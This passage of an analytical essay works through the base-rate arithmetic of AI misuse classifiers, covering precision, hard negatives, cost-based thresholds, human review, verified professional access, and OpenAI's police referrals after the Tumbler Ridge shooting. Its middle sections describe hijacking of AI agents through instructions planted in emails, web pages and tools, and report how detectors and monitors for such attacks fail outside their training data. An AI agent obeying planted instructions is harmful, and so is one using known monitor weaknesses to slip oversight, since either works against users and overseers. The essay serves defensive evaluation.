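Those figures are enough to calculate precision for any assumed base rate. If the stronger classifier would flag one conversation in 1,000, only about 7% of the self-assessment flags would match its flags. If it would flag about one in 79, half would match. A match shows only that two AI systems gave the same label, and the stronger one makes mistakes too. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

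### What counts as a false flag?

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends heavily on what the classifier is supposed to find. In an invented example, a biology classifier flags 1,000 requests. Of these, 900 are about virology or another restricted subject, 20 ask for something that would really help someone make a weapon, and one comes from a person who wants to make one. Precision is 90% if the target is a dual-use topic, meaning one with both beneficial and harmful uses. It is 2% if the target is a harmful request and 0.1% if the target is a malicious person.

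Anthropic uses the term "false positive" inconsistently. The Fable 5.1 system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". By that definition, a flag on a vaccine researcher's question about a restricted virus is correct. But the company also describes blocks within the safety margin as false positives, even though it intends them.

The cybersecurity rules show why a classifier can't simply aim at malicious people. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

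- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware, which give attackers far more than they give defenders.
- High-risk dual use, such as penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system) and writing exploits.
- Low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Many of these requests get through, but the safety margin still blocks a large fraction.
- Benign uses, such as debugging and installing patches, where any block is probably a mistake.

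Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful requests in the high-risk category differ in who is doing the work and with what authorization. A hired tester and an attacker could type the same words, and no threshold can separate identical texts. Anthropic therefore blocks both until it has better ways to limit access to people it can verify.

Biology has the same difficulty. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Cases like these are *hard negatives*, innocent cases that closely resemble guilty ones. A classifier that almost never flags recipes or poems may still flag most questions from vaccine researchers. Its overall false-alarm rate then depends mainly on the share of requests that come from vaccine researchers.

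### Hard negatives and hijacked agents

The effect of hard negatives has been measured most clearly for a related problem, detecting when AI agents have been hijacked. Agents read emails and web pages and act through tools such as payment services. An attacker can plant instructions in something an agent reads, so that it works for the attacker instead of the user. Detectors look for signs of hijacking in the record of the agent's tool calls, which is very similar to searching audit logs for intrusions, the problem Axelsson studied.

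*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. The eleven came from targeted searches, so others may do better.

The researchers then tested detectors of their own at lower attack rates. One had an AUROC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.879, meaning that a randomly chosen hijacked session had an 87.9% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. AUROC doesn't depend on how common attacks are, but precision does. With 2% of sessions hijacked, this detector's precision was 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for every true one.

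We can infer that a flag from this detector multiplies the odds of a hijack by about four. About 80% of its flags would be correct on a test set that was half attacks, but about 0.4% would be correct if one session in 1,000 were hijacked.

Precision also depended on the mix of innocent sessions. At the 2% attack rate, changing only the share of hard negatives moved it between 0.039 and 0.117. The researchers had set the threshold to catch 80% of hijacked sessions in the training data. If the detector caught the same share in testing, those precisions imply false-alarm rates of about 40% and 12%. Two teams could therefore test the same detector at the same attack rate and report precisions that differ by a factor of three if they included different innocent sessions.

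Detectors that did well on the benchmark they were trained on also did no better than chance on another, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. One of these designs reached 0.996 when the researchers trained and tested it within that second benchmark. AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's goal, did much better, with an AUROC of 0.930 and no training on either dataset. Even so, when run on an open model, it would have a precision of only 0.096 at a 2% attack rate. These tests used synthetic sessions and recordings of older models, and the attackers did not adapt to the detector, so real precision could be higher or lower.

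Abbasi and colleagues also found that thresholds fixed on training data failed when the agents worked in a new domain with unfamiliar tools. If a misuse classifier's threshold flagged 1% of ordinary chats in testing but 3% in use, false alarms would triple, and precision would fall to about a third of its earlier value if the detection rate stayed the same. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their earlier classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They could not infer from that rate how often the final system would flag Claude's own users, so they needed the shadow run on production traffic.

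## When is a mostly wrong alarm still worth acting on?

Most fire alarms are false, yet few people would remove theirs. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* uses this example to show that false alarms can be a small inconvenience in exchange for saved lives. The example is also an objection to treating Axelsson's result as a case against detectors. Whether to act on a flag depends on precision and on how much harm a false alarm or a missed detection would do.

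### A rule based on costs

Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged case is guilty. If nothing else is known about the case, $p$ is the detector's precision. Let $C_{\text{false}}$ be the cost of acting against an innocent case and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of failing to act against a guilty one. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p) \times C_{\text{false}}$, and doing nothing has an expected cost of $p \times C_{\text{miss}}$. Acting is cheaper when the second cost exceeds the first, which rearranges to

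$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The break-even probability is 50% if a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, and 1% if a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm.

The next table applies the rule to three responses, using invented figures for the harms involved. A fallback to a less capable model gives an innocent user a slightly worse answer. A ban makes them lose work and go to the trouble of an appeal, and a police referral may bring armed officers to their door.

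| Response | Cost if the user is innocent | Break-even probability if a miss costs $100,000 | Break-even probability if a miss costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | $1 | 0.001% | 0.00001% |
| Account ban | $1,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Police referral | $50,000 | 33% | 0.5% |

If a miss costs $100,000, a fallback is worthwhile even when only about one flag in 100,000 is right, but a police referral requires one in three to be right. The same classifier can therefore be good enough for one response and far too weak for another. Scientific American reports that face-recognition cameras in Cardiff scanned about 170,000 football fans in 2017 and flagged 2,470 of them, 2,297 wrongly. This 7% precision may be fine if an officer only compares two photographs, but not if every flag leads to an arrest.

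$C_{\text{miss}}$ should include only the harm that acting would have prevented. If an attacker can rephrase the request or switch to another company's model, a fallback prevents very little harm, and even a response that does little damage when the alarm is false may not be worth using.

### Where the rule can mislead

Unlike a false fire alarm, which mostly inconveniences the people the alarm protects, a false police referral harms someone who gains almost nothing from it and never agreed to the tradeoff. The rule adds up harms regardless of who bears them, and the company that chooses the response bears little of $C_{\text{false}}$ itself. Al-Sibai reported for Futurism that people were incensed when OpenAI disclosed that it might tell the police about ChatGPT users who threatened others.

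The rule also treats each flag as a separate decision. Axelsson feared that security officers would stop paying attention if too many alarms were false. If they do, each false alarm makes them less likely to act on a true one, and $C_{\text{false}}$ rises with the number of false alarms.

Very large harms cause a different problem, because the rule can justify reporting everyone. Suppose a guilty user could start a pandemic that costs $1 trillion. A $50,000 police referral would then be worthwhile whenever the probability of guilt exceeded one in 20 million. If one user in a million were guilty, every user's probability would be above that threshold before any detector ran.

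Using the worst possible outcome as $C_{\text{miss}}$ overstates the harm a referral would prevent. If only one guilty user in 10,000 would succeed, and a referral would stop half of those, the expected harm prevented is $50 million and the break-even probability is 0.1%. But nobody has measured either rate, and if the chance of success were 100 times lower, the break-even probability would rise to about 9%. A company or government can justify almost any number of false alarms by assuming a large enough harm. The security expert Bruce Schneier estimated, according to Scientific American, that searching phone records and similar data for terrorists would raise tens of millions of false alarms for every real threat. At $100 of an agent's time per alarm, finding one threat would cost over $1 billion.

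### What a second stage adds

An operator can try to raise a low $p$ by collecting more evidence. One way is to add a second screening stage, as Anthropic has done.

Suppose one exchange in a million is harmful. The first stage catches 90% of harmful exchanges and flags 10% of innocent ones. The second catches 90% of the harmful exchanges it receives and flags 0.5% of the innocent ones. For 100 million exchanges, the numbers are:

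| | Harmful | Innocent | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the first stage | 90 | 9,999,990 | 0.0009% |
| Flagged by both stages | 81 | 50,000 | 0.16% |

The two stages together have a detection rate of 81% and a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. The first stage multiplies the odds of guilt by 9 and the second by 180, for a combined factor of 1,620. Even so, only about one final flag in 618 is correct. With the invented costs above and a miss that costs $100,000, a final flag justifies a fallback but not a ban or a police referral.

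The gain shrinks if both stages make the same mistakes. In the example, the second stage flags 0.5% of the innocent exchanges *that the first stage passes on*, which are the suspicious-looking ones. Suppose instead that the developer measured the 0.5% on ordinary traffic, and that the first stage also flags every innocent exchange that the second one does, perhaps all questions from vaccine researchers. The second stage would then flag 5% of the innocent exchanges it receives. The combined false-alarm rate would be 0.5%, ten times the rate in the example, and the probability of guilt would drop to about 0.016%. The second stage alone would do at least as well, so the first stage would save computation but add no useful evidence.

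An extra review stage can also fail to clear any requests. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited CASCADE, their own detector for malicious instructions planted in the tools that AI agents use. CASCADE allows a request, blocks it or refers it to a person. In a test of 5,000 samples, they added a language model to review uncertain cases. The model ran on about a third of the requests, taking 2.5 seconds each, and cleared none, though it changed 1,492 referrals to blocks.

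### Evidence from a whole account

Someone planning serious harm may need many requests, which gives a classifier many chances to flag one. Suppose a harmful project takes 100 requests, and a weak classifier flags 5% of harmful requests and 0.1% of innocent ones. If each request is flagged independently, the chance that the classifier flags the project at least once is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. But about 9.5% of innocent accounts would also get at least one flag over 100 requests.

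Requiring three flags works much better. About 88% of guilty accounts would reach three, compared with 0.015% of innocent ones, so reaching three flags multiplies the odds of guilt by about 5,900. If one account in 100,000 were guilty, an account with three flags would have a 5.5% chance of being guilty. That is high enough to justify a ban at the invented costs, again assuming a miss costs $100,000.

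Repeated flags can also share a cause. A virologist who triggers the classifier once will probably trigger it again, so the third flag adds little evidence beyond the first. If one innocent account in 1,000 were flagged as often as a guilty one, the probability of guilt after three flags would fall from 5.5% to about 0.85%, just below the break-even point for a ban.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* compares m-strike policies, which call for action after a fixed number of alarms, with waiting-time policies, which specify how long to wait before acting on an alarm. Because acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, the paper derives the optimal waiting time, then a "myopic" rule that is easier to put into practice. In simulations, the myopic rule behaved much like the optimal one and did better than m-strike policies.

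Waiting also gives a guilty user time to continue. In the example above, the third flag on a guilty account would arrive after 60 requests on average. That may be soon enough to stop a long project, but it is too late to stop someone who needs only one answer.

### Human review and its workload

A human reviewer can look at context that a classifier lacks. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag accounts and conversations, and trained staff who then assess the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case for deeper investigation, and users can appeal. If reviewers dismiss most false alarms, few innocent users are banned, but a stranger may still have read the private conversations of those who were flagged.

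Reviewing flags also takes a lot of work. The two-stage example produces 50,081 flags per 100 million exchanges. If a service handled that many exchanges a day and each review took three minutes, it would need about 313 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Each of them would see a harmful exchange only about once every four working days, which would make it hard to stay alert. If they still recognised 90% of the harmful exchanges and escalated only 1% of the innocent ones, about 13% of the cases they escalated would be harmful. That justifies a ban but still not a police referral if a miss costs $100,000.

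Real teams may be much smaller. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

A published false-alarm rate may leave out requests referred to human reviewers. Without the added language model, CASCADE had a false-alarm rate of 1.51% counting only blocked requests, but 11.70% counting referrals too. It referred 68.5% of all test samples, though that share would be lower in ordinary use, where attacks are rarer than in the test set (about 70%, based on the researchers' figures). But CASCADE also referred about a tenth of the innocent samples. At that rate, a service with a million innocent requests a day would send about 100,000 of them to reviewers.

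### Verified access for professionals

When a hired security tester and an attacker type the same words, verifying users can add evidence that closer reading of the text cannot. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 requests for attack code, 990 from professionals and 10 from attackers, so 1% of the flags point to an attacker. If 90% of the professionals verify themselves and the classifier stops flagging them, 99 professionals and 10 attackers remain, and about 9% of the flags point to an attacker. Verified users also face fewer blocks on legitimate work.

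Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers three levels of access to the company's recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and checking vulnerabilities. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access covers authorized penetration testing and writing exploits. Only organisations can apply, with up to 75 users each. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
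- Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government, sets no target time and allows up to 25 users.

Anthropic prohibits some activities at every level, including extortion and mass destruction of data. It also warns that its classifiers may still block approved users doing permitted work.

This shifts some of the burden of false alarms from verified professionals to people who don't qualify for verification. A penetration tester who works alone cannot get Red Team Access. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with security certifications, among other requirements. Attackers may also try to steal a verified account, though Anthropic's security conditions, which include multi-factor authentication and short-lived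 access keys, should make that harder.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), about a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it saw no credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. On February 10, 2026, a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and injured at least 25. Police identified the account's owner, who died at the scene, as the suspect.

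The classifier had flagged this case, and the miss came later, when OpenAI decided against its most severe response. The company told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause, which is roughly the trade-off in the cost rule.

Two weeks after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's new referral rule in a letter to Canada's AI minister. OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, so that it could refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. Under these criteria, O'Leary wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account to the police. O'Leary also disclosed that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's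 name became public. OpenAI promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, periodically review its automated thresholds and set up a direct contact with Canadian police.

In September 2026, British Columbia announced that it had sued OpenAI in California over the dispute, and its attorney general said the company had refused to share the attacker's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

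### What is known about police referrals

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), which summarises a company post of October 30. That is more than two a day, but on the order of one in a million of OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users. The company did not say how many referrals led police to a real danger. It also gave no baseline, as Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot tell how much the new criteria increased the number. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports and 28 emergency requests from governments, but no count of referrals over violence.

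OpenAI also announced milder responses in the same post. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly. These steps do less harm to an innocent user than a police referral, so they make sense at a much lower probability of guilt.

In one case whose outcome is public, OpenAI reported a 25-year-old Florida man to the FBI after he told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on USA Today's coverage, the woman told police he had been harassing her by phone and text since the breakup. Police arrested him in May 2026. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*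 (박, 2026) reported that he had told ChatGPT he had bought guns, but that his lawyer said he owned none. The referral led police to a real stalker, but nobody can know whether it prevented a murder.

Tumbler Ridge shows how much harm a miss can do, but it doesn't settle how readily OpenAI should refer users to the police. Suppose OpenAI had banned 1,000 accounts that looked just like the attacker's. If one of those users went on to attack someone, the probability that any given user would attack was 0.1%, and referring them all would have meant 999 needless police referrals. If 100 did, the probability was 10%. The Tumbler Ridge account would look the same in either case. Only the users who attack make the news, so the public never learns how many similar users did nothing.

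We also don't know what a referral would have achieved. The Journal reports that local police already knew the attacker, had visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. At the invented cost of $50,000 per false referral, referring a user who has a 0.1% probability of guilt is justified only if the referral would prevent about $50 million of harm on average when the user is guilty. If we value each life at $10 million and assume that every attack would kill eight people, referrals would have to stop more than 60% of attacks.

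OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with anonymized examples and what it calls relevant data. To show whether the new criteria are too strict or too loose, the report would need to include what police found after each referral and what happened to the users OpenAI banned without telling the police.
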